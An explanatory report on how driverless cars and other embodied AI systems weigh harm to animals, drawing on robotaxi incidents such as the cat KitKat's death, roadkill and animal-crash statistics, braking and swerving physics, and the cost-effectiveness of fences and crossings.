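# How embodied AI systems should weigh animals in decisions that cause physical harm

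## What the decision is and where it has already arisen

An embodied AI system is a machine whose software senses its surroundings and chooses physical movements. Driverless cars are the best-known kind, and others include delivery robots, drones and robot mowers. These machines share streets, lawns and airspace with animals, and injure or kill some of them. A machine can often lower that risk by braking, steering, waiting or avoiding a place altogether. Each of these measures has drawbacks, which may affect passengers, other road users, property or the time a job takes. The decision is how to weigh harm to animals against these drawbacks, and it involves engineering, ethics and law.

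Most of the evidence concerns cars with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all of the driving in the conditions its makers designed it for. Such a car may have to decide whether to wait three seconds longer at the kerb, or whether to brake a little harder on a main road at a slightly greater risk that the driver behind runs into it. Few of its decisions resemble the philosopher's puzzle in which somebody has to die.

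### The death of KitKat

At about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a driverless taxi ran over KitKat, a tabby cat, outside Randa's Market, the shop where he lived on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that operates the taxis, confirmed the collision on 30 October. In a statement printed by Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, Waymo said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

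Two witnesses gave the site a different account the next morning. They had seen the cat sit in front of the stationary car for about seven seconds, walk underneath it, and head back towards the pavement as the car moved off. The right rear tyre then ran over the back part of his body. Another driver on the street said the taxi had swung out across the bus lane faster than he would expect a person to on such a busy block.

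In December the shop's owner released security camera footage. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes a bystander named Meg Brigman hurrying over to the car, crouching by the front and trying to lure the cat out. The cat retreated towards the rear instead, Brigman stood up and moved back, and the car pulled away. Mission Local (2025) timed the cat's stay under the car at about 25 seconds and concluded that the video contradicted Waymo. But SFist's *Newly Released Video Shows Moment Bodega Cat Was Killed on 16th Street* (2025) described the same footage and judged the "darted under" claim true.

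Each reading fits part of the film. KitKat did go under the car by himself, and he moved further back when Brigman reached for him. But the phrase "as it was pulling away" is hard to reconcile with 25 seconds beside the front tyre. A Waymo spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, told The New York Times that the company had left Brigman out of its statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame.

The more important uncertainty is whether the car's sensors detected the cat while he sat in front of it. Waymo did not respond when Mission Local asked to see the onboard video. Barna confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath, so once KitKat passed below the bumper, the car could account for him only by using stored data from an earlier detection. Speaking about driverless cars in general, Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that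 they lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. But a better memory would not have saved KitKat if this car never detected him.

Brigman believes that a human driver who saw a stranger kneel in front of the car would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, thought Waymo's software was good at predicting what a passer-by will do next but probably could not infer from the woman's crouching that something was wrong. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco each year. The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the city's animal control agency then had the bodies of 12 cats in its cooler, all probably hit by cars in recent weeks, though none of these deaths had become news.

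### Two dogs, a duck and a quarrel between companies

An earlier case is better documented on the question that KitKat's case leaves open. Around midday on 21 May 2023, a Waymo car travelling at about 23 mph killed a small dog in San Francisco. An employee was at the wheel as a safety driver, ready to take over. According to *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023), the dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the safety driver reported being unable to see it. Waymo said its system had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. Waymo then reconstructed the collision in simulation, replacing its software with a model it had built of a driver who is always attentive and never tires, and found that this model could not have avoided the dog either.

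Another Waymo car hit a small, unleashed dog at about 8 p.m. on Sunday 30 November 2025, in the city's Western Addition. A passenger travelling with his wife and children wrote that the dog had been "rolling around in the street", but SFist reported that it had run into the road. In KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, the passenger said that his family screamed, that he tapped at the screen but found no way to stop the car, and that it drove on. The animal control agency had only an unconfirmed report that the owners had the dog put down, but Barna told The New York Times that it had died. The passenger thought a human driver might also have hit the dog, but was sure that one would have responded differently to a bump and screaming passengers.

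In Austin, Texas, a test car belonging to the company Avride ran over a duck near Mueller Lake Park on 31 March 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1678*). A safety driver was behind the wheel. A resident told Axios, in *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*, that the car neither slowed nor stopped after hitting the bird. He also alleged that it had run a stop sign beforehand, which Avride denied. According to Audacy's *Avride reroutes self-driving cars after killing duck near park in Austin*, the duck was resting by its nest, but according to Landymore's *Sitting Duck*, it was wandering away from the nest. If the duck was walking, the car needed to predict its movement as well as detect it. Avride excluded streets around the lake from its testing and gave its safety staff further guidance. In a statement printed in FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving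 car runs over, kills duck*, the company said it was evaluating technical fixes but did not disclose whether the car had detected the bird.

By October 2026 avoiding animals had become a selling point for robotaxis. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced on 3 October that the company's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10. He wrote that the main problem left to solve at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). Musk then called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in a livestreamed interview (Price, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, 12 October 2026; Ghanamma, *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’*, 2026, republished from the Daily Mail). He said that Tesla had solved the problem and would send out an update, but gave no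 data or timetable. In one twelve-month period, Tesla reported an animal collision involving a supervised robotaxi and Waymo reported at least nine animal collisions, but the two fleets differ too much in size and operating conditions for these counts to show whose cars are safer for animals.

### What research there is

Incidents like these cannot establish how often robotaxis hit animals. *The Death of KitKat*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, adds the case of a Labrador that survived being hit by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, but concedes that three cases in two and a half years prove nothing statistically. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo's own safety comparisons don't provide the rate either, because the figures it cites are for serious crashes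 and crashes that cause injury, and a fleet could do very well on those measures while still running over many cats.

In *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt to collect evidence. They searched for academic work on animals and self-moving machines, screened 933 papers and kept 45. They added 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions of real encounters, leaving out company promotions and staged tests. They also interviewed eight experts, including ecologists, animal behaviourists and autonomous vehicle researchers.

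Only 9 of the 45 articles were empirical studies of animals meeting such machines. The other 36 discussed animals within wider debates or only mentioned them. The nine include studies of drones and wildlife, dogs and delivery robots, guide dogs, and hedgehogs and robot mowers, but none of the examples that Tran and colleagues list is about a driverless car and a loose animal. The count understates the technical literature because the search excluded papers solely about topics such as detection algorithms.

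The authors sorted the concerns they found into five areas: physical harm, changes in behaviour such as stress and avoidance, problems for people with service animals, ethics and regulation, and disturbance in cities, such as a barking dog holding up pavement traffic. In the videos of road vehicles, successful detections outnumbered failures, but people choose what to upload, so that ratio doesn't measure how often the systems work. In two videos, a Tesla using its driver-assistance software failed to detect a stationary deer at night and hit it. In others, the dashboard display showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian.

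### Four kinds of failure

A machine that hits an animal it could have avoided has failed in at least one of four ways. It may have failed to detect the animal or lost track of it. It may have detected the animal but misjudged its movement. It may have done both correctly but continued anyway because its software prioritized a smooth ride or an on-time arrival over the animal. Or it may have driven on after hitting the animal, when stopping would have allowed someone to help.

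The cases involving stationary deer are clearly failures of detection. KitKat's death probably is too, whether the car never detected him or detected him and then lost track of him. Waymo says its car did detect the dog in the 2023 collision. Tran and colleagues, drawing on online discussion, describe what appears to be the same case and add that neither the car nor the safety driver braked. That is equally consistent with a misjudged path and with a dog that appeared too late for anyone to react. If the dog appeared too late, the only decision open to criticism is how fast to drive past parked vehicles. In the November 2025 collision, the car responded badly after contact, and public accounts do not explain what happened just before it. Bystanders can do little to correct such a response, because the only official option for someone outside a Waymo is to scan a code on the car that opens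 a web page with contact details.

Summaries tend not to distinguish between these failures. The OECD's automatically generated entry, *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns*, attributes the deaths of both the cat and the dog in late 2025 to a failure to detect them, although Waymo's published statements on the dog don't settle whether the car detected it. No company has acknowledged that, in any of these incidents, its car detected an animal, could safely have avoided it, and gave it too low a priority. Low priority may still have contributed, but an outsider cannot tell from a video.

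### What an animal weight does

Ranking is the only failure that a weighting governs directly. The animal weight is the number you multiply harm to an animal by to compare it with a stated harm to a human. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dog's death has a weight of 0.001 relative to a person's, and that braking hard would remove a 50 per cent chance of killing the dog. The benefit of braking is then 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005 of a human death, so braking is worthwhile if it adds a risk of less than 1 in 2,000 that a person dies.

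If the software has not detected the dog, the probability in that sum is zero and the weight makes no difference. When the software is unsure, the weight has some indirect influence. Say the system gives a dark shape on the road a 20 per cent chance of being a dog. The benefit of braking falls to 0.0001, so the car should accept only a fifth of the added human risk it would accept if it were certain. A higher weight would make it brake for shapes it is less sure of. People who give animals more weight may also pay for sensors under the car, or for a stop button that a frightened passenger can find.

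Why an animal should have any weight is a separate question, and answering it requires two terms. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. A car might avoid a dog only because the dog belongs to someone, and the report on the 2023 collision held by California's Department of Motor Vehicles listed the dead dog under property damage. On that view, a stray counts for almost nothing. Waymo sent condolences to the dog's owner without knowing whether the dog had one. If the dog has moral status, its death counts the same whether or not it had an owner.

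### What stands on the other side

Three kinds of trade-off recur. In the first, protecting an animal puts people at risk, as when hard braking or a swerve endangers passengers or other traffic. Most discussions of the ethics focus on this trade-off, but it played no visible part in KitKat's death, where the alternative was for the vehicle to stay parked.

Far more often, protecting the animal conflicts with protecting property or output, as when avoiding it would scratch a bumper, make a passenger late or slow a delivery round. One expert Tran and colleagues interviewed said that sparing animals loses money because deliveries take longer. The same expert pointed out that software can make the trade-off explicit, since a developer can set how strongly a vehicle avoids animals, and imagined a button that turns the avoidance on or off. Companies already make this trade-off at a coarser level.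 According to Musk, Tesla gave up late-night fares to protect pets its cars might not detect, and Avride stopped using some streets after the duck incident. People made both choices in advance for a whole fleet.

The choice can also be between animals. A car that steers around a dog may hit a bird, and a company with money for one improvement may have to choose between protecting pets in cities and deer on country roads. The experts disagreed about what should guide such choices. One admitted to valuing a dog above a spider because the dog is cuddly and the spider creepy. Another asked whether rarity should count, given that some species have only a few hundred members left, and two mentioned the culling of wild horses in Australia to protect native frogs. The expert who had imagined the button warned that any ranking of animals rests on values and that its makers should not present it as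 science.

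## What a collision does to animals and people, and what braking or swerving changes

Robotaxis account for a tiny share of the animals that vehicles kill. Almost all the evidence on what a collision does and how much braking or swerving helps comes from cars with human drivers. The physics also applies to driverless cars, but some of the figures partly reflect how startled people react.

### How many animals die on roads

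Loss, Will and Marra estimate in *Estimation of Bird-Vehicle Collision Mortality on U.S. Roads* that vehicles kill between 89 million and 340 million birds a year on US roads. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Threats to Birds* lists vehicles among the five leading direct causes of bird deaths in the country.

Most estimates of bird deaths on U.S. roads are based on searches for carcasses along roadsides. A later study asked drivers to record the birds they hit. *Novel approach to estimating avian mortality from vehicle–bird collisions on U.S. roads*, a summary by WEST, the consultancy whose staff wrote the study, puts the total at about 96 million collisions a year, near the bottom of the earlier range. But that total is based on 125 recorded collisions in about 2.3 million km of driving, and drivers can easily fail to notice a small bird hitting the bumper.

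The usual estimates for Europe are 194 million birds and 29 million mammals killed on roads each year. The University of Reading's *Roadkill study identifies animals most at risk in Europe* (2020) explains that these estimates are based on 90 roadkill surveys in 24 countries. Some of those surveys found very high local rates. Road Ecology's *Roads Threaten Millions of Birds and Mammals in Europe Each Year* mentions yearly rates of seven blue tits per kilometre in Portugal and nine bats of one small species per kilometre in the Czech Republic. The European totals extrapolate from such rates to species and roads that nobody surveyed, so they could be far off.

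It also leaves out amphibians and reptiles. A four-year project in Spain counted all vertebrates, and the Doñana Biological Station's *Up to 55 million vertebrates may be dying on Spanish roads* (2025) reports that amphibians, lizards and small birds are among the groups most at risk. The 55 million is an upper estimate, but it covers only Spain.

Collisions with small animals are easy to miss. Scavengers carry off their bodies, or traffic flattens them within hours. Some animals land in the verge or crawl away to die. A frog leaves no dent, so nobody calls the police or an insurer. Surveyors can adjust their counts for carcasses they probably missed, but the adjustment is an estimate.

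The number of deaths is also a poor guide to which species are in danger. The European researchers found that the species vehicles kill most often are generally common, and that other species are at greater risk of disappearing from an area. Designing a car to kill as few animals as possible would therefore require different priorities from designing one to protect threatened populations.

### Crashes with large animals

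Collisions with deer and other large animals are better recorded because they damage cars. In *How likely are you to have an animal collision?*, the US insurer State Farm estimates that American drivers made over 1.6 million animal collision claims between July 2025 and June 2026. Deer are first on its list of animals, dogs fourth and cats seventh. In the year before, deer accounted for more than 1.1 million of 1.7 million claims (State Farm, 2025).

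Police receive reports of far fewer collisions. Potter's *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year* gives yearly figures of 353,800 police-reported crashes, 49,725 injuries and 277 deaths, from an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study of 2020 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counts fewer deaths. Its *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) lists 210 for 2024, and its figures for 2020 to 2024 average about 200 a year.

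IIHS counts a death only if the crash began with a vehicle hitting an animal. The plan for the AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) also includes vehicles that crashed while trying to avoid an animal. Such crashes probably account for most of the difference of 77 deaths a year between the two counts.

WGMD's *AAA: Vehicle-Deer Collisions Peak in Fall* (2025) gives much higher annual figures of 2.1 million deer crashes, $10 billion in losses, 59,000 injuries and 440 deaths. The casualty figures probably go back to a 2019 review that *Trends and Characteristics of Human Casualties in Wildlife–Vehicle Accidents in Lithuania, 2002–2022* (Balčiauskas, Kučas and Balčiauskienė, 2024) also cites. The 2024 paper gives annual figures for Europe of about 300 human deaths, 30,000 injuries and a billion euros of damage.

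The average animal-strike claim in Delaware was $5,620 in 2024, and WGMD attributes the recent rise in claim costs largely to the cameras and sensors in newer vehicles. In Australia, the insurer AAMI handled more than 24,000 wildlife claims in 2025 and wrote off over 4,500 vehicles, according to CollisionWeek's *Australia’s AAMI Reports More Than 24,000 Animal Collision Claims in 2025* (2026).

Since hitting a deer does this much damage, designers who cared only about passengers and repair costs would still have good reason to make a car brake for one. Hitting a cat or a hedgehog rarely dents a car, so whether the car brakes for them depends much more on the weight its designers give to the animal itself.

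### How people get hurt

When a car hits a deer, the front of the car takes most of the blow. A moose stands higher, so the bumper strikes its legs and its body comes over the bonnet into the windscreen and roof, at the level of the passengers' heads. Moose and camels typically weigh over 500 kg and stand 6 to 8 feet tall, according to *Investigating factors influencing fatalities and injuries in animal-vehicle crashes* (Zawad, Almannaa and Alkahtani, 2025), and hitting one can cause lasting injuries to the head, face and neck.

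In State of Maine crash records for 2020 to 2024, about 16 per cent of 1,209 moose crashes injured or killed someone, compared with 3 per cent of 30,322 deer crashes. Maine values crashes using federal estimates that range from $10,600 for property damage alone to about $10.1 million for a human death. Applying these to the state's counts gives an average cost of about $16,000 for a deer crash and $63,000 for a moose crash. Neither average includes a value for the animal's death.

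The contrast is wider in Lithuania, where the usual deer is the roe deer, which weighs about 28 kg. Police recorded more than ten times as many collisions with roe deer as with moose, but Balčiauskas and colleagues report injuries in 49 roe deer collisions and 170 moose collisions. That is about 6 in 100 moose collisions and fewer than 2 in 1,000 roe deer collisions. The researchers also found a very close correlation (0.96) between an animal's body mass and the number of people hurt, but they calculated it only for crashes that injured somebody.

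About half of the 1,403 Saudi crashes that Zawad and colleagues analysed injured or killed someone, and 88 per cent of them involved camels. Nearly all took place on roads with limits of 100 km/h or more. Official records probably over-represent serious crashes there, as they do elsewhere. In Maine, reported turkey crashes caused injuries twice as often as deer crashes. The more likely explanation is that drivers seldom report hitting a turkey when it does no harm, though a turkey can break a windscreen.

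Motorcyclists have no bodywork around them and may fall even after a light impact. *Study finds high risk of injury or death in motorcycle deer collisions* (Freedman, 2025) describes a study of Michigan police reports in which 509 of 2,445 riders and passengers in deer crashes died or suffered severe injuries. Across all vehicles, only about 5 per cent of crashes with large animals injure anyone. *Pay or prevent?* (Abra, Granziera and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 90 per cent of animal crashes involving motorcycles or bicycles in São Paulo state hurt or killed people.

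Helmets appear to protect riders, though the evidence is mixed. In Michigan, severe injuries and deaths were more than twice as common among riders without helmets. *Patterns in deer-related traffic injuries over a decade*, which covers patients at the Mayo Clinic, found no such link but attributes this to its small sample.

Motorcyclists make up nearly half of the 277 yearly deaths in the AAA Foundation's count, so the risk to a robotaxi passenger is a good deal lower than readers might infer from the headline totals.

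### Hitting the animal or leaving the lane

American authorities and insurers tell car drivers to brake firmly and stay in their lane, even if that means hitting a deer. But in a survey reported in *Contradiction and Complacency Shape Attitudes towards the Toll of Roads on Wildlife*, 49 per cent of respondents said they had swerved to avoid an animal, and 78 per cent said they had braked. Almost half said the animal's size would affect what they did.

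At high speed, a car needs less road to move aside than to stop, but swerving can carry it out of its lane. A car at 100 km/h that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves 2 m to the side in one second while travelling 28 m down the road, compared with the 48 m it needs to stop under hard braking. By then it is also moving sideways at about 14 km/h. Steering back equally hard to stop that movement takes another second and another 2 m, so the car ends up 4 m from its original line, more than the width of most lanes. Braking during the swerve uses grip that the tyres need for steering.

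The most direct comparison of outcomes comes from New Jersey crash data that Potter reports, in which 4.5 per cent of drivers who struck a deer were hurt, against 27 per cent of those who swerved and hit another vehicle or a fixed object. This is good evidence that a swerve that ends in another collision is worse than hitting a deer. But the data leave out every driver who swerved and hit nothing, so they do not show that swerving is six times as dangerous.

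That omission matters because swerving could be safer for drivers overall. If driving straight on always meant hitting the deer, and a swerve that hit nothing hurt nobody, swerving would injure fewer drivers as long as fewer than one swerve in six ended in a crash, since a sixth of 27 per cent is 4.5 per cent. Police records don't show the real fraction, because drivers who swerve without crashing have nothing to report.

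For a moose, Maine's 16 per cent replaces the 4.5 per cent, and swerving is safer until almost six in ten swerves end in a crash. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from two states, but it is consistent with the AAA study, which limits the advice against swerving to deer-sized animals and excludes moose, elk and bison. For a cat, the risk to people from driving straight on is close to zero, so almost any swerve that could end in a crash increases the risk to them.

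Official advice sometimes blames swerving more than the data support. The State of Michigan's *Watch For Deer All Year* attributes the deaths and injuries in most vehicle-deer crashes to drivers who veered out of their lane. In the IIHS figures for 2024, however, hitting the animal was the most harmful event in 63 per cent of deaths. Rollovers accounted for 12 per cent, and collisions with fixed objects and with other moving vehicles for 8 per cent each. If the 77 further deaths a year in the AAA count all followed attempts to avoid an animal, the share due to hitting the animal would fall to about 45 per cent.

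In Lithuania, 13 of 21 fatal crashes consisted only of the impact, and a failed swerve was the primary cause of only about 1 per cent of injury crashes. Here too, the records may miss drivers who crashed without hitting the animal. Balčiauskas and colleagues suspect that the national statistics list some wildlife accidents under "unexpected obstacles".

The Minnesota Department of Public Safety tells car drivers not to swerve for deer, but it tells motorcyclists to brake as hard as they can and says they can swerve if a crash is imminent and there is enough space. Motorcyclists have much more to gain than car drivers from missing the animal, because more than 71 per cent of motorcycle-deer crashes involve an injury, according to Michigan's brochure.

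The advice for cars suits a human driver who has a fraction of a second to react and hasn't checked the next lane. An automated driving system tracks the next lane continuously and can in principle calculate whether the car would stay on the road if it swerved. Some swerves that would be reckless for a person may be safe for the machine, but we can't tell how many from data on human drivers.

### A stopping-distance example

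Braking in lane looks quite different once reaction time changes. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, when an animal appears 45 m ahead. The car can slow by 8 m/s every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. Before the brakes act, it covers its speed multiplied by the delay. Only the remaining distance is available for slowing down, and the impact speed is:

v = √(v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t))

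Here v₀ is the initial speed, a the deceleration, d the distance to the animal and t the delay. If the expression under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. If v₀t is greater than d, the car reaches the animal before braking begins and hits it at speed v₀.

With a delay of 0.2 s, which a machine might achieve, the car travels 5.6 m before braking and has 39.4 m left. The square of its impact speed is 771.6 − 2 × 8 × 39.4, or about 141, so it hits the animal at 11.9 m/s, or about 43 km/h. With a human driver who takes 1.5 s to react, the car travels 41.7 m of the 45 m before braking and hits the animal at about 96 km/h.

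The table changes one or two conditions at a time. For the wet road it assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s².

| Initial speed | Distance to animal | Road | Impact speed, 0.2 s delay | Impact speed, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 45 m | dry | 43 km/h | 96 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 30 m | dry | 70 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 60 m | dry | stops | 79 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 45 m | dry | stops | 81 km/h |
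| 80 km/h | 45 m | dry | stops | 63 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 45 m | dry | stops | stops |
| 100 km/h | 45 m | wet | 70 km/h | 98 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 45 m | wet | 34 km/h | 70 km/h |

In the original case, the quicker reaction cuts the car's energy at impact to about a fifth, because energy rises with the square of speed. This helps the passengers a lot, but the deer may still die at 43 km/h. The deer does get about half a second longer before the car arrives, enough for an animal trotting at 5 m/s to cover nearly 3 m. Impact speed matters much less for a small animal under a wheel. KitKat, for example, died beneath a taxi that was only pulling away from the kerb.

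The 0.2 s applies only once the software has recognised something worth braking for. If recognising the deer takes another second, the machine hits it at 87 km/h and loses most of its advantage.

### Slowing down beforehand

The row for 90 km/h is the most useful one for a designer. At 100 km/h the machine hits the animal at 43 km/h, but at 90 km/h it stops with just under a metre to spare. Lower speed shortens both the distance the car covers before braking and the braking distance, which shrinks with the square of speed. For an animal 45 m away on a dry road, the machine can stop in time from up to about 91 km/h and the human driver from up to about 63 km/h. On the wet road, these limits fall to about 73 and 54 km/h.

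A car that has slowed down in advance may never have to choose between hitting a deer and risking a collision with the vehicle behind. Its passengers are also safer, but their trip takes longer. Driving 10 km takes 40 seconds longer at 90 km/h than at 100, and 90 seconds longer at 80. On a busy road, a slow car can also provoke other drivers into overtaking, which is risky.

The delay need not apply to the whole journey, because collisions cluster at certain hours and in certain months. In Lithuania, 47 per cent of injury crashes happened within an hour of sunrise or sunset. *Losses due to animal strikes*, HLDI's analysis of US insurance claims from 2014 to 2023, found that animal-strike claims were more than three times as frequent in November, when deer mate, as in August. The peak month depends on the species. In Maine, deer crashes are most frequent in November and moose crashes in June.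 A fleet operator could lower speeds only on particular roads at particular hours.

Human deaths in the IIHS figures peak at a different time of year from deer collisions, with the highest number in 2024 between July and September. Summer motorcycling is a plausible reason. A schedule aimed only at preventing human deaths would therefore miss the weeks when cars hit the most deer.

### The vehicle behind

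Braking hard for an animal can endanger people in the traffic behind. A Canadian court convicted a driver who had stopped on a motorway for ducks, after a motorcyclist and his daughter ran into her car and died. State Farm advises drivers to brake hard if nobody is behind them, and otherwise to slow down and tap the brakes as a warning.

Crash records measure this risk poorly. In the Lithuanian data, a second vehicle ran into the first in one of the 21 fatal crashes and one of roughly 360 injury crashes. In the IIHS data, a collision with another moving vehicle was the most harmful event in 16 of the 210 deaths, but that category includes head-on collisions. Both datasets consist almost entirely of crashes in which somebody hit an animal, so they usually leave out drivers who braked hard, missed the deer and were then struck from behind.

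Braking hard for a deer can cause a rear-end collision if the car behind is too close. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, the second 28 m (one second) behind the first, and the second driver needs 1.5 s to react. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s² and the second then brakes equally hard, they collide at a closing speed of about 43 km/h. Any speed the first car lost by hitting the deer would increase the closing speed. The second driver would have needed a gap of about 42 m to avoid a collision.

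If the first car brakes at only 4 m/s², and the driver behind can still brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 9 m is enough. But the first car then hits the deer at 77 km/h instead of 43. There is no reason to accept this harder impact if the road behind is empty, but there may be if a motorcycle is 20 m behind, depending on whether the animal is a deer that could hurt the passengers or a cat that almost certainly won't.

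Earlier detection makes this trade-off less severe. A car that detects the deer 102 m ahead and reacts in 0.2 s can stop in time by braking at 4 m/s².

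## How roads are built to keep animals and vehicles apart

A car doesn't have to decide how to respond to a deer that never reaches the road. Road agencies have spent decades trying to keep large animals off roads or slow drivers where animals cross. In *How Effective Is Road Mitigation at Reducing Road-Kill?*, Rytwinski, Soanes and colleagues (2016) pooled 99 estimates from 50 studies of such measures. For mammals of 10 kg or more, fences combined with crossings reduced deaths by 83 per cent, roadside animal-detection systems by 57 per cent, and reflectors by 1 per cent.

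These averages may be too favourable, because the journal articles in the sample showed signs of publication bias, meaning that successful trials seem to have been more likely to be published. They also provide little evidence about cats or hedgehogs, since 59 per cent of all the estimates concern large mammals. Fences with crossings worked less well for small mammals, amphibians and reptiles.

### Fences and crossings

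A deer fence is about 2.5 m tall and runs along both sides of the road. Some fences have an apron, a strip of mesh at the base that stops animals from digging underneath. The fence leads animals to an underpass or an overpass, which is often a planted bridge. Some animals still get onto the road side of the fence, so engineers add jump-outs, earth ramps from which a trapped deer can jump down to the side away from the road.

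Crossings without fences had no detectable effect on roadkill in the pooled studies. Fences alone reduced roadkill by 86 per cent across all species, while fences with crossings reduced it by only 51 per cent. The crossings probably did not cause this difference, because the fence-only studies had stronger designs and their fences averaged 11.4 km, nearly three times the length of the fences with crossings.

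A fence's length matters because animals walk around its ends. Huijser, Duffield and colleagues (2022), in *Cost–benefit analyses of mitigation measures along highways for large animal species*, expect a well-maintained fence to prevent at least 80 per cent of collisions with large mammals if it covers 5 km of road or more. Rytwinski and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of length, although their data for large mammals suggested that longer fences work better. They also found signs that some deaths move to the fence ends. Studies that counted carcasses there reported an average reduction in deaths of 46 per cent, compared with 59 per cent in studies that did not.

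A long fence without crossings would be cheaper, but Huijser and colleagues advise against it because it splits animal populations. Putman and Langbein (2024), in *Deer Vehicle Collisions*, a review for Scotland's nature agency, add that deer with no other route eventually force their way through. One of the two inspected a new dual carriageway in Essex two years after contractors fenced it and found more than ten places where deer could get in, such as under gates and where cars had broken the fence. Deer that get in may be unable to get out. *Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions and Mitigation*, which covers South Korea, raises the same concern about raccoon dogs and Korean hares.

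Crossings also have to suit the species. Putman and Langbein describe a German survey of 824 bridges and tunnels, which found that deer judge an underpass by its height times its width, divided by its length. Roe deer need a ratio of at least 0.75, and red and fallow deer need about 1.5. An underpass 4 m high, 7 m wide and 30 m long has a ratio of 0.93, so roe deer would probably use it and red deer probably wouldn't.

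Crossings can also be built in the wrong place. *If you build it, will they come?* compares the sites of crossings in Texas with 26 places where vehicles had hit ocelots, which are small spotted wild cats. On average, the older crossings were 204 km from the nearest of these places, and the recent ones were 4 km away.

### Warnings, speed limits and deterrents

At Nugget Canyon in Wyoming, vehicles used to kill about 130 mule deer a year on 12 miles of highway. Officials built a fence that led the deer to a single crossing on the road surface, with flashing lights to warn drivers. According to the Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *Safe Passage*, vehicles then killed almost as many deer as before. The state later built underpasses and overpasses at Nugget Canyon and two other places. The Northern Rockies Conservation Cooperative's *Traffic Thresholds in Deer Road-Crossing Behavior* (2018)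 reports that these cut collisions by more than 80 per cent.

Drivers soon ignore permanent warning signs. Roadside detection systems are meant to prevent this by using heat sensors or infrared beams to switch on a sign, and sometimes a lower speed limit, only when an animal approaches. Putman and Langbein consider them the most effective option for unfenced roads and cite a nearly 80 per cent fall in collisions at a series of Swiss sites, but they caution that firm data are still scarce. They also describe an American trial in which an ordinary deer sign changed neither speeds nor collisions, even with flashing neon lights, although drivers slowed by 13 km/h when a dead deer lay beside the road.

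The most careful test of lower night speed limits is *Effectiveness of Night-time Speed Limit Reduction in Reducing Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions* (2019), by the Northern Rockies Conservation Cooperative and The Nature Conservancy. Researchers lowered the limit from 70 to 55 mph between dusk and dawn at six sites in Wyoming. Drivers slowed by only 3 to 5 mph. Collisions did not fall at the three winter sites, which the researchers compared with control stretches. The three migration sites had somewhat fewer collisions, but the study design there was weaker, and the lower limit may not have been the reason.

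This experiment shows that the signs failed, but not what happens when traffic actually drives at 55 mph. Under the assumptions of the earlier stopping-distance example, a driver who reacts in 1.5 s needs about 108 m to stop from 70 mph, 99 m from 66 mph and 75 m from 55 mph. The Wyoming drivers therefore got little more than a quarter of the reduction in stopping distance that they would have got by obeying the new limit.

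Reflectors throw headlight beams onto the verge to startle deer or make them wait. Putman and Langbein report that a review of 76 studies found no convincing evidence that reflectors prevent collisions. In one German video study, animals were more likely to leave the roadside when reflectors were present, but the effect lasted only about 16 days. Car-mounted whistles are no more effective. Tests of six designs found that they mainly produced sound at 3.3 or 10 kHz, and the 3.3 kHz sound is hard to distinguish from tyre noise.

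### When a fence pays for itself

In 2020 dollars, the median cost of fencing both sides of a kilometre of road was about $99,000, or $170,000 with an apron. A large underpass cost about $474,000 and an overpass 50 to 60 m wide about $5 million. Huijser and colleagues calculate how many collisions a measure must prevent to justify its cost. Their 2022 report updates a widely used model from 2009, and a handout from the Center for Large Landscape Conservation still uses it alongside insurance data from 2025.

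The calculation begins with the average cost of a collision. It multiplies the average number of human injuries and deaths per collision by the values that the US Department of Transportation uses for them. A death counts as $11.6 million, a figure derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The animal is counted at its passive use value, which is what people would pay to know that such animals exist and will still exist for future generations.

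They then spread the cost of the measure over 75 years and divide:

break-even collision rate = yearly cost per km ÷ (cost per collision × share of collisions prevented)

A fence with an apron, jump-outs and an underpass every 2 km costs $25,388 per km per year at a discount rate of 3 per cent. If it prevents 86 per cent of collisions and each deer collision costs $19,089, it breaks even at 25,388 ÷ (19,089 × 0.86), or about 1.5 deer collisions per km per year. The last row of the table repeats the calculation without the animal's value.

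| | Deer | Elk | Moose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle repair | $4,418 | $7,666 | $9,435 |
| Human injuries | $6,116 | $14,579 | $26,811 |
| Human deaths | $3,480 | $23,200 | $46,400 |
| The animal | $5,075 | $27,751 | $27,751 |
| Total per collision | $19,089 | $73,196 | $110,397 |
| Break-even rate per km per year | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Break-even rate without the animal | 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

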